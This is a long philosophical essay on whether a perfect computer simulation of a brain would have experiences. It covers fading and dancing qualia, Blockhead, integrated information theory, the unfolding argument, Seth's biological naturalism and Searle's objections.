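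If Chalmers is right, the robot's experience must change at some point as instructions it never reaches are deleted. Bishop thinks it absurd that such deletions could affect experience. He borrows the form of his argument from Chalmers's own thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one, in which Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would fade while behaviour stayed the same.

Chalmers objects that the replacement parts in his case still respond to their inputs, whereas Bishop's final robot, like a clockwork toy, does not. Bishop replies that losing this sensitivity can't matter. He imagines a fault that makes the camera's memory always hold an image of a red square. The robot would then report red whatever was in front of it, but the program would run as usual, so the robot's experience should stay the same.

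This reply is weak because the fault cuts the robot off from the outside without changing how the program would respond to a different image in its memory. *Does neural computation feel like something?* makes the same distinction with glasses that turn everything green. The glasses hold what enters the brain constant, but the connections inside it keep working. Similarly, a dreamer is mostly insensitive to the room, but her neurons still respond to one another.

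Bishop's deletions are also ambiguous. In the three-neuron example, one could delete B's unused responses but leave B firing because it receives a pulse from A, or one could replace B with a part that fires at step 3 no matter what A does. Both versions produce the same numbers. The first is still a causal process, and deleting the unused responses plausibly makes no difference to consciousness. In the second, A no longer causes B to fire, and one could reasonably say that this does make a difference. Bishop needs the second version, or something even looser, to get from the robot to a rock, because a rock has no separate parts that correspond to B and C and affect each other in the right way.

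### Actual links and possible responses

These cases look alike, but they remove different things. Some keep the links active during the run, and others keep only the right responses to inputs that don't occur:

| Case | Same sequence | The original links are active | Would respond correctly to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clamp that never has to act | Yes | Yes | No |
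| Overwriting replay | Yes | No | No |
| Scattered neurons on a schedule | Yes | No | No |
| Olympia | Yes | No | Yes |

If the sequence is enough, every row has the experience, including the scattered neurons. If the right responses are what matter, Olympia has the experience and the brain with the idle clamp loses it. Both results are hard to believe, and requiring the original links to be active avoids them. The idle clamp then makes no difference, because the neurons still drive one another. The overwriting replay, the scattered neurons and Olympia all lack something that happens in an ordinary run.

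In everyday life, one event often causes another even though a backup would have produced the same result. If one person throws a stone through a window while another stands ready to throw if she misses, her stone still broke the window. The clamp is also a backup, since B would have fired even if A hadn't. If causation depends on what would have happened, perhaps A doesn't really make B fire, but the stone example suggests that it can. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a device like the clamp, which would force a man called Jones to commit a crime if he changed his mind. Jones commits the crime without any intervention, and Frankfurt concludes that he is responsible. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes the parallel and adds that the cells under the idle clamp still affect one another in the mechanical sense.

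A functionalist can go further and deny that the idle clamp changes the brain's organisation. A glass packed in foam won't break if you drop it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, the link from A to B has the same strength under the clamp, which only blocks the effect the link would have on B if the inputs were different. *Does neural computation feel like something?* counts the clamp as part of the computation because the combined system responds differently to red light. The combined system does respond differently, but experience might depend only on how the neurons are organised.

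This reply works less well against Olympia's rusting chains, because rust weakens the links themselves. Someone who thinks a computation is just the right table of responses still has to say that the rust ends the toothache. Maudlin therefore allows that computation may be *necessary* for experience, but adds that the system's activity must directly support the right responses. A brain's activity normally does, since the synapses that carry signals in one situation also determine much of what would happen in others.

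### The reading the argument needs

The evidence for line 2 comes from people whose neurons were driving one another, including the paralysed volunteers, the dreamers and the man who learned to spell with a tone. Even the patients who saw a flash when surgeons stimulated the visual cortex fit this description, because the rest of the brain still responded in the usual way. These cases therefore support the claim that the same causal process brings the same experience, but not the stronger claim that the same sequence would do so however it came about.

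An internalist can therefore read $B(x) = B(y)$ as requiring the same values over time, produced by the same interactions among neurons. On this reading, line 2 implies nothing about the replayed woman or the scattered brain, because neither is in the same brain state as the woman who saw the light. Someone who believes a replay would be conscious can still accept line 2, but needs another argument for that belief.

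This also limits which simulations could have the same experience. A computer that displays a recording of an earlier run reproduces only a sequence. A program that calculates each voltage from the earlier ones at least has the right form, but the computer's own parts may not affect one another as the neurons do.

A stored file of a brain at one instant describes the brain's state but doesn't carry out the causal process. For the three neurons at step 3, it might hold the voltages 0, 12 and 8, along with the strengths of the links. In the file, the 12 doesn't make B fire, and C never gets from 8 to 12, even though, as an internalist might point out, a complete description of a brain at an instant, synapses included, fixes what its neurons would do next, given the laws of nature and its inputs. If the values alone were enough for experience, a printout of them would have an experience too.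 Being able to load and run the file isn't enough either. A brain under deep anaesthesia still has its synapses and could have experiences later, but we don't think it is having them now.

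## Whether the same organisation in a computer gives the same experience

Suppose the causal process in a woman's brain determines what she experiences. A computer will then have the same experience only if it shares the feature of that process that determines the experience. Functionalists think this feature is the brain's functional organisation, so silicon chips that preserved it could replace her neurons without changing her experience. The argument about simulations relies on this claim in line 3a.

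Early functionalists relied on the thesis that different kinds of physical state can realise the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain as an example. If physical states with nothing in common can all be the same pain, then pain can't be identical with any one of them. But the animals that make this thesis plausible all have neurons, so they don't show that silicon could realise pain too.

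Thought experiments haven't settled the question either. Block noted that the people of China could in principle signal to one another in the same pattern as a brain's neurons, but he found it bizarre to suppose that this would create a group mind. Chalmers (1995) replies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce consciousness, even though they do.

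Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. He defines functional organisation by how each component's next state depends on earlier states and on inputs. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to fix how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share your waking experiences. He claims only that the principle is a law of nature, not that it is logically necessary.

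### Matching outputs or matching the inside

Pelczar's main example is Blockhead, a human body controlled by a lookup table instead of your brain. The table is an Excel workbook connected to the body by radio. Each sheet lists possible states of the body's senses. Next to each state is a signal for the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The entries make the body do exactly what it would have done with your brain. Nobody could build Blockhead, because it would take more resources than the universe contains.

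Mainstream functionalists think Blockhead has no mind, but Pelczar thinks it has a mind just like yours. He starts with thoughts, leaving experience for later, and argues that beliefs and desires are whatever is mainly responsible for our behaviour. He identifies this as the way the brain's motor neurons respond to its sensory neurons, and adds that evolution shaped the wiring in between mainly for its effects on behaviour. Mainstream functionalists can reply that thinking is *how* the brain controls behaviour, so something that controlled behaviour differently might not be thinking. In the same way, evolution favoured muscles because they move bones, but another device that moved bones wouldn't be a muscle.

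Pelczar's view doesn't imply that paralysed people have no minds. The inputs and outputs he means are at the edge of the brain, so a brain keeps the right dispositions even if its motor neurons no longer move anything.

A brain emulation copies the brain's internal wiring and therefore matches its inputs and outputs, so Pelczar and mainstream functionalists can agree that it would have experiences. They disagree about a program that reproduces a brain's responses by some other method, such as the future version of ChatGPT that Pelczar imagines running on a robot brain.

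### Replacing the visual cortex

Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* gives an earlier and simpler version of Chalmers's arguments. Suppose a surgeon replaces your visual cortex with a gadget of wires and transistors that sends the rest of your brain exactly the signals the cortex would have sent. The rest of your brain does what it would have done anyway, so you say and think the same things. Zuboff finds it absurd that things could look different to you, or that you could have gone blind, when the change could not affect anything you say or think.

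One might object that red and blue could have swapped throughout your experience without anything seeming out of place. Zuboff answers by imagining that gadgets replace only the left half of your visual cortex, which handles the right side of what you see. If colours on the right had changed, they would clash with colours on the left and in your memories, but you would go on treating both sides as the same. He then replaces the other parts of the brain in the same way until only gadgets are left.

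This last step is less secure. While the surgeon has replaced only half of your visual cortex, everyone can agree that you are conscious and can compare the two sides. Once gadgets have also replaced the parts that do the comparing, it is unclear whether a conscious subject is still making the comparison. Zuboff would say that the earlier steps have already shown that gadgets preserve experience, but in those steps a conscious person could still check the gadgets' output.

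### Swapping neurons one at a time

Chalmers makes the replacement gradual. Philosophers call the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, *qualia*, and his fading qualia argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a silicon duplicate of you, with the same functional organisation, would have no experience.
2. A series of cases leads from you to the duplicate. In each case one more chip takes the place of a neuron, and the organisation never changes.
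3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes in one step or fades gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish in one step. Replacing a single neuron would then end a whole field of vivid experience, and no known law of nature has jumps like this.
5. It is also very unlikely to fade, because someone halfway along would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
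6. So the duplicate very probably has experience after all.

Chalmers imagines the person halfway along, whom he names Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, but he hears only a distant rumble. Joe's beliefs and behaviour don't change at all as his experience fades, whereas people who are falling asleep stop believing that they are wide awake.

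The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might know what was happening and want to cry out that he was going blind, but instead hear his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's head could be this horrified thought, because his remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the other neurons used to do. For Searle to be right, Joe's thoughts would have to be able to change completely without any change in how his brain works.

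### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument is meant to show that the duplicate would have experience, but not that it would have *your* experience. The duplicate might see blue where you see red. The people in between could see intermediate colours just as vividly, so they wouldn't be badly wrong about their experience as Joe is. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is about this possibility:

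1. Suppose a silicon duplicate would see blue where you see red.
2. If surgeons replaced your brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would make a noticeable difference to the colour.
3. At that step, they could install the silicon circuit beside the neural one, with a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colour you see change back and forth.
5. Your functional organisation would stay the same throughout, so you would notice nothing.
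6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention could miss such a change. So the duplicate very probably sees red.

The second premise follows from simple arithmetic. Let $D$ be the difference between the two colours, and let $E_i$ be the experience after $i$ tenths of the brain are silicon. The changes along the way must add up to at least $D$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} d(E_{i-1}, E_i) \;\ge\; D$$

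So at least one step must make a difference of $D/10$ or more. For red and blue this difference is noticeable, but for two very similar shades of red it might not be. Chalmers admits that the argument can't rule out such a slight difference, though he thinks it would be strange if the laws of nature allowed only slight ones. He also admits that a switch can't change someone's past, so the argument doesn't count against Dretske's view that a person's history helps determine their experience. Chalmers finds that view implausible for other reasons.

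Pelczar uses the same argument to support his own view, with a workbook in place of the silicon circuit. The workbook sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the visual cortex but does none of its internal processing. The person again notices nothing when someone flips the switch, and Pelczar concludes that the workbook preserves visual experience. Mainstream functionalists who accept Chalmers's argument then have to explain why an unnoticeable switch shows that a chip preserves experience but not that a workbook does. They could say that a workbook might preserve experience when it replaces one area but not when it replaces a whole brain, but someone could say the same about chips.

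### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

All these arguments assume that the replacement does exactly what the original did. Godfrey-Smith doubts that it could, because he thinks small differences in timing and other details would accumulate as more neurons were replaced. The person's behaviour would also change in small ways, so experience might fade as the brain's functioning changed, much as it does when people get drowsy.

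Chalmers has replied that because neurons are noisy, a chip only has to respond in one of the ways the neuron might have. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so comparing single responses misses differences that build up over time. This is a good reason to require chips that change with use as neurons do. But noise would also make two runs of the same living brain diverge, and nobody thinks this makes experience fade. And if Joe still described the uniforms in the same words, a delay of a few milliseconds wouldn't explain how he could be so wrong about them.

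Neurons also affect one another in ways that are harder to copy than their firing. Block mentions neurotransmitters that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and gap junctions, which are channels that let molecules pass directly between neurons. Godfrey-Smith adds the electrical oscillations that spread across large areas of the brain. These come largely from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire, so a chip that copied only the firing would leave them out.

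The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. Many kinds of brain activity besides firing play crucial roles, she says, which makes it much less likely that very different materials could support the same mental states. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces Anil Seth's views, gives the example that neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

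Chalmers answers that his principle is only about duplicates, and that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there can be no silicon duplicate. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells could have a brain's organisation. But the argument about simulations also needs line 3b, the claim that the computer has that organisation, so defending 3a doesn't help if no computer can have it.

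A simulation avoids some of the difficulties that a chip in a skull would face. The chip has to exchange real molecules with real neurons, fast enough to keep up with them. In a simulation the neighbouring neurons are simulated too, so the program can represent the chemicals and electrical fields as numbers. It can also take an hour to calculate a second of brain activity without changing the order or relative timing of events. The difficulty of building a perfect chip is therefore a stronger objection to the replacement arguments than to the claim that a program could copy a brain's organisation.

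Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, even someone who thinks these properties are necessary for consciousness could accept that some machines might have them.

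### Whether a change could go unnoticed

Block thinks the replacement arguments beg the question even if the chips are perfect. The chips would keep everything the person says and does the same whether or not her experience changed, so her report of no change wouldn't be evidence that her experience had stayed the same. Chalmers accepts that doing the experiment would be pointless, because we already know what the subject would say.

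He relies instead on the observation that rational, attentive people are good at judging obvious features of their own experience. But all the people observed had brains made of neurons.

Some people with biological brains also make large mistakes about their experience. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because such patients don't reason normally, while Joe does. According to Mogensen, Block answers that Joe isn't functioning normally either, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience give the wrong results. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as yours because they have the same organisation. Block objects that this assumes that whether they work properly depends only on their organisation.

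Zuboff discusses another kind of mismatch, in which damage cuts the visual cortex off from the brain's speech areas. The patient may say he is blind, although he uses sight to move around and handle things. Zuboff thinks the patient sees, but his speech doesn't reflect it. This shows that sincere reports can be wrong, but the patient's behaviour reveals his mistake, and a broken connection explains it, whereas Joe has no broken connection.

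Chalmers's best reply is that if experience could change without your noticing, you would have to doubt your experience in ordinary life too. The molecules in your brain are always changing, so the colours you see might be changing back and forth right now. But Block doesn't have to take this worry very seriously. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, it should stay stable as long as new molecules do the same chemical work as the old ones, which a silicon chip wouldn't do.

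Zuboff argues that evolution makes this reply hard to accept. If the difference between red and blue depended on two chemicals that could swap places without affecting behaviour, it would be luck that the same colour goes with the same things in sight, memory and imagination, because evolution can select only for effects on behaviour. But the chemicals do affect behaviour in an ordinary brain, even if something else could have had the same effects. In the same way, it isn't luck that a car has petrol in its tank, even though a battery could also make it move.

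So the replacement arguments show what someone who denies organisational invariance has to accept, but they don't prove that it is true, and Chalmers doesn't claim that they do. If perfect chips are possible, Block, who denies it, has to accept that a rational person could be badly wrong about vivid experiences even though nothing in how her brain works explains the mistake.

### Between fading and vanishing

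Mogensen offers opponents of functionalism a way to avoid this difficulty. He notes that Chalmers, who in the 1990s thought the switch was the stronger argument, now prefers the gradual replacement. Mogensen thinks the gradual argument leaves out a third possibility besides fading and vanishing, that there may be no definite answer about whether Joe is conscious.

Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. The statue still depicts Aristotle throughout, but at some point it becomes unclear whether it counts as a bronze. If an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, Joe's case may be similar. The pattern in his head is the same as yours, but it is no longer clear whether a mixture of neurons and chips counts as a brain. On this view, Joe has either your vivid experience or none, and there is no fact about which. He doesn't see pale pink.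 Nobody who is definitely conscious is therefore wrong about their experience, and there is no particular neuron whose loss definitely ends it.

This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find impossible to accept. It does seem that there either is or isn't something it is like to be Joe. But Schwitzgebel lists sharp boundaries among ten features that are only possibly essential to consciousness. Mogensen also points out that conscious animals evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe.

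There is a bigger difficulty if surgeons replace the neurons for vision first. Joe then has silicon for seeing and neurons for everything else. If experience needs neurons, he should hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he can see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of one whole. Joe would then have the whole experience or none of it, or there would be no fact about which. Chalmers accepts much the same view, so he has little basis for objecting to this part of the reply. Block can't easily give this reply, because he thinks local brain activity can be conscious without depending on the whole.

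### From chips in a skull to one processor

In Chalmers's series, each chip is a separate object that receives signals from its neighbours and sends signals on. An emulation on an ordinary computer doesn't need a separate physical part for each neuron, because a single processor can update the simulated neurons one at a time, reading numbers from memory and writing back new ones.

Chalmers extends his argument to such cases by imagining that a tiny person takes over each neuron's job. Fewer and fewer people then share the work, keeping written notes on the state of each neuron, until one person does it all. Chalmers argues that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the experience should survive too. It wouldn't belong to the tiny person, who only helps the marks affect one another.

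The argument extends to a computer only if the organisation survives there. In the earlier example of three neurons, C is at 8 millivolts just after B has fired. The processor halves C's voltage to 4, finds that B has fired, adds 8 and stores 12, so C fires. If someone had lowered B's stored voltage beforehand so that B didn't fire, the processor would have stored 4 for C. The value for B therefore affects the value for C, unlike in a replay that overwrites each voltage. This seems to satisfy Chalmers's definition, because a memory location can be a component and its next value depends on the other values in the right way.

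But moving all the work to one processor changes more than the material. Neurons that were active at the same time now take turns, and every influence of one neuron on another passes through the processor. The processor also spends time fetching and storing numbers, which neurons don't do. If these changes affect the organisation that matters for consciousness, someone can consistently believe that a brain made of chips would be conscious but the single processor wouldn't be. Integrated information theory gives one reason to think the changes do matter.

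Functionalists can reply by applying the fading argument to the doubling up of jobs. As the jobs merged one by one, the subject's judgements would stay the same, so it is implausible that her experience would fade. She would soon be too slow for a real basketball game, so she would have to be in a simulated world that ran at her speed. This reply is no stronger than the original argument, because it relies on the same premise that experience couldn't fade unnoticed.

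### Combining the two steps

In Chalmers's thought experiments, the body stays connected while surgeons replace the brain, so his arguments are about whether the brain's material matters to experience, not whether the body does. Whether the brain alone is enough for experience is a separate question. Each question can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible positions.

In this table, "organisation is enough" means that copying the organisation of whatever experience depends on (the brain alone, or the brain and body together) would reproduce the experience. The table covers only simulations that actually have this organisation and that copy a conscious brain.

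| | Organisation is enough | Organisation is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The brain is enough** | An isolated simulated brain would have experience. Adding a simulated body wouldn't be necessary. | Neither an isolated simulated brain nor one with a simulated body would have experience. |
| **The brain is not enough** | A simulated brain with a simulated body would have experience. An isolated simulated brain would not. | Neither an isolated simulated brain nor one with a simulated body would have experience. |

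Chalmers's view belongs in the top left, and Block's in the top right. The enactive view belongs in the bottom left if only the organisation of a living body matters, and in the bottom right if experience needs a body that really takes in matter and energy.

"Neither" in the right-hand column assumes that the computer has nothing relevant besides the right organisation. A different kind of machine might have whatever else experience requires. The bottom-left cell assumes that the brain lacks only a body. If Dretske is right that history matters, the simulation would also need the right kind of past.

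## Why a perfect simulation might have no experience

Someone can accept that the brain is enough for experience and that a computer could copy the brain's organisation, yet still think the simulation would feel nothing. They then have to say what the simulation would lack.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In 1980 Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He likewise saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything, and he later said the same about consciousness.

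Searle's best-known example is a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back perfect answers without understanding a word. Critics suggested a program that instead copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she answers. Searle replied by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes. Each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firing and not the brain's power to cause mental states.

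The man's ignorance proves little, since nobody claims that he understands. Searle and his critics disagree about whether the whole system of pipes understands, so his answer depends on how absurd the reader finds the idea that it does. He also didn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter, because he thought scientists would have to find that out.

The comparison with a storm holds only for some things. Water wets your coat because its molecules cling to the fibres, and a computer simulating a storm contains only numbers that stand for water. But if you simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, enter 7 × 8 and get 56, the simulation has really multiplied. According to Seth, a simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing. Computation isn't enough for storms or digestion, because they consist partly of water or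 food. He thinks it is enough for at least some forms of intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system can do.

A simulated brain would lack experience if experience is like a storm's wetness, which a simulation doesn't reproduce, but would have it if experience is like a calculator's arithmetic, which a simulation does perform. The examples don't show which of the two experience resembles.

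Functionalists sometimes reply that a simulated storm would wet the people inside the simulation. Kanai and Ma point out that simulated water can make a virtual body float and dissolve virtual salt. Seth answers that a simulated person would *feel* wet only if computation were enough for experience. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the simulated person's feelings as evidence.

### Integrated information theory and the hardware

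Integrated information theory gives a more definite account of what a simulation lacks. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) explains that the theory starts with the essential properties of experience and asks what kind of physical system could have them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list five such properties. An experience exists for its subject. It has structure, and it is specific, which makes it different from other possible experiences. It is unified, so you see the word HONEYMOON as a whole, not as HONEY and MOON separately. It also has definite limits, so you aren't also having a second experience with a little less in it, or one that runs a thousand times faster.

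The theory turns each property into a physical requirement. Since an experience exists for its subject, the system must have causes and effects within itself, not only effects on other things. Since an experience is unified, dividing the system must destroy some of those causes and effects. The quantity $\Phi$ (phi) measures how integrated a system is. Since an experience has definite limits, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious, and the theory calls this system a complex. The theory identifies the experience with the complex's cause-effect structure, which specifies how its parts, alone and in combination, constrain its past and future states.

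A program can't be a complex, because the theory applies only to physical things that affect one another. In a computer, these are the transistors and wires. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They have a reason for this comparison that Searle lacked, because on their theory experience, like gravity, depends on what is physically there.

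### A tiny computer that copies a pair of units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and simulates the other system exactly. They conclude that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does.

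An even smaller example, with a simplified measure of integration, shows how this could happen. Suppose two units, A and B, copy each other at every step:

$$A(t+1) = B(t), \qquad B(t+1) = A(t)$$

If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. To test whether the pair is integrated, replace the signal from A to B with the toss of a coin. A still does the right thing, but B now does so only half the time, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to ½. The loss is

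$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Cutting the link from B to A costs the same, so there is no free way to divide the pair.

A computer could simulate the pair with two memory cells, *a* and *b*, and a spare cell, *c*. It carries out one instruction per tick:

| Instruction | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy *a* into *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy *b* into *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
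| Copy *c* into *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After three ticks, *a* and *b* have swapped values, as A and B do in one step. But during any single tick, one cell affects another, and no other cell affects the first in return. The only possible feedback is from a cell to itself, when it keeps its value. In the first tick, for example, *a* affects *c*, but *c* affects neither *a* nor *b*. Replacing any signal from *c* with a coin toss would change nothing, so the three cells don't form an integrated whole.

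However, if you look only at every third tick, *a* and *b* affect each other exactly as A and B do. The theory allows longer time steps and larger units, so its defenders need a reason not to count this. They can say that the signal from *a* reaches *b* only through *c*, so the pair relies on something outside itself. Adding *c* to the group doesn't solve this, because the computer always overwrites *c*'s old value before using it, so cutting *c*'s effects on the others makes no difference. The claim that a computer lacks the right structure therefore depends partly on the theory's rules about which groups and time scales count.

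According to integrated information theory, two systems can go through the same overall states and still differ in their experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three systems, each made of three on-off units, that behave the same overall but are wired differently. The first two are equally irreducible as wholes, but the second has fewer causal distinctions and relations, so its $\Phi$ is lower. If the theory is right, the second system's experience would be less rich than the first's.

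### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support the theory's claims about systems like these. Their argument relies on unfolding, which Kanai and Ma illustrate with their system of two components, *x* and *y*. Each component's next value depends on the other's last value, so the system contains a loop. An engineer could get the same outputs without a loop by building a separate *x* and *y* for every time step, with each pair's values calculated from the pair before. To run for ten steps, the unfolded system needs 22 components instead of two, including the starting pair.

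Integrated information theory says that a system without loops has no integrated information and therefore no experience. The objection is then:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
2. For any network with loops, there could be an unfolded network that gave the same reports and behaved the same way for as long as the test lasted.
3. The theory implies that the network with loops may be conscious and that the unfolded one is not.
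4. So if scientists can trust the reports of both networks, the theory is false, and if they can't, they have no way to test what it says about them.

*The unfolding argument* (2019), a blog post, adds that such theories imply that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. It suggests that brains have loops because loops are efficient, just as a loop in a program saves memory. Defenders of the theory can accept this explanation. Evolution might have favoured loops because they save space and energy, and conscious brains could have been the result.

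The philosopher Niccolò Negro replied in 2020 that the objection assumes a science of consciousness must start with observations of other people, whereas integrated information theory starts with experience. But his reply helps only if the theory's physical requirements follow from the five properties it attributes to experience. For example, you can agree that your experience is unified without agreeing that $\Phi$ measures its unity.

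Kanai and Ma instead reply that scientists could tell the two networks apart by interfering with their parts. In the looped system, they could change everything that followed by holding the one *y* component at a fixed value, whereas in the unfolded system they would have to hold every *y* separately. The difference between the networks is therefore real and measurable. But the test would only identify which network had a loop, and scientists would still need another reason to think that the loop mattered to experience.

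The objection also applies to many other theories. Mainstream functionalists deny that Pelczar's lookup table has a mind, although its outputs match a brain's, and nothing the table reports could prove them right either. Anyone who thinks a system's internal workings matter to whether it has a mind has to rely on something besides its reports.

Scientists can still test integrated information theory on human brains. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it have trouble walking and speaking but don't report being less conscious. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits that barely affect one another. That is some evidence for the theory, but other theories can also explain why the cortex matters more. This kind of evidence doesn't show whether the theory is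 right about computers, because it all comes from the reports of people, who have biological brains.

### Brain-like hardware

The theory allows for nonliving things to be conscious. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that, under the theory, a neuromorphic computer, whose hardware imitates the brain's, could be conscious if its neuron-like parts had cause-effect structures similar to ours. Each neuron in such a machine would have its own circuit, which would act directly on the circuits it connects to, whereas in an ordinary computer every influence passes through the processor. The same brain model could therefore have experiences when run on a neuromorphic computer but almost none when run on an ordinary one.

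The label "neuromorphic" doesn't guarantee this, because in many such chips the simulated neurons take turns using shared digital circuits. On this theory, whether a system is conscious depends on how its physical parts affect one another.

Critics object that integrated information theory implies that some simple machines are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of identical logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, even though it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. People who find this absurd have a reason to doubt the theory, but its defenders can reply that our intuitions about such grids are unreliable.

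The theory also implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire. Disabling it would change the experience even though the brain's activity stayed the same. Maudlin found this kind of result incredible for Olympia's idle machinery, and anyone who agrees with him should reject it here too.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* contrasts this view with integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

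Seth first argues that you can't cleanly separate what a brain computes from the matter that computes it. You can with an ordinary computer, because engineers designed it so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Brains evolved without pressure to keep the two separate. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly as a form of cell maintenance, to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places.

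Seth also draws on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. An ordinary program is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine that runs it. But this independence from the machine takes energy, since the hardware must keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably tied to the particular tissue that carries them out.

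These points make it less likely that someone could copy a short "program" from a brain and leave the biology behind. They don't show that a detailed simulation would lack experience, because it could also represent the nitric oxide and the oxygen compounds as numbers. Seth agrees that a computer can simulate any mechanism, at least approximately. He suggests measuring how much the brain's large-scale activity depends on finer details. If knowing those details didn't help scientists predict or control the large-scale activity, that would be evidence that a simulation could leave them out, though it wouldn't show that the simulation was conscious.

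The second part of the case is meant to show that life itself matters to consciousness. Seth thinks perceptions and emotions are all the brain's best guesses, and that guesses about the body exist mainly to keep it alive. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while what we see seems to be objects in space.

Every cell also works to stay alive, continually rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Computers, like car factories, don't produce themselves. Seth connects cells to perception through the free energy principle, according to which living things stay within a narrow range of states by reducing the mismatch between the signals they predict and those they receive. He suggests that metabolism and perception may be the same physical process. If so, there is no point in the brain where the biology stops and a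 separate computation begins.

Seth leans towards a version of this view in which a simulated brain would lack experience because nothing in the computer would be alive. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, so a machine that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious.

Seth says that his case isn't conclusive and that the larger claims of the free energy principle are still in dispute. His argument also has a gap, because even if our experiences exist to keep us alive, it doesn't follow that only living things can have them. Wings evolved because they helped animals survive, but an aeroplane can fly without being alive. Seth could answer that flying is something a system does, whereas experience may depend on what the system is. The storm and calculator examples didn't settle whether it does, but his account gives a reason to take the biological answer seriously.

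Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who says consciousness requires living matter has to say what living matter contributes. They agree that a simulation wouldn't be conscious if no other material could make that contribution, but if another material could, being alive isn't necessary. Kleiner's objection that many of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things fits this second case. But Seth can ask functionalists to argue for their view too, since every system we know to be conscious is alive.

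Seth also considers milder versions of his view. One, which he says Chalmers named "computational biological naturalism", holds that experience is a kind of computation that only living things can carry out. An ordinary computer could then approximate that computation by running a different one. Seth leaves open whether this would be enough for experience.

### Whether a computation depends on an observer

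Another objection, which Searle made in 1990, is that an object computes only if someone interprets it as computing, just as a piece of paper is money only if people treat it as money. He supported this by arguing that the molecules in the wall behind him were probably moving in some pattern that matched WordStar, an old word-processing program. A toothache doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so if Searle is right, experience can't be computation.

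Putnam's example of the rock shows how easily a physical process can be interpreted as running a program. Suppose the rock cools through four temperatures, and a program goes through the states "on", "off", "on" and "off". If you call the first and third temperatures "on" and the other two "off", the rock has "run" the program.

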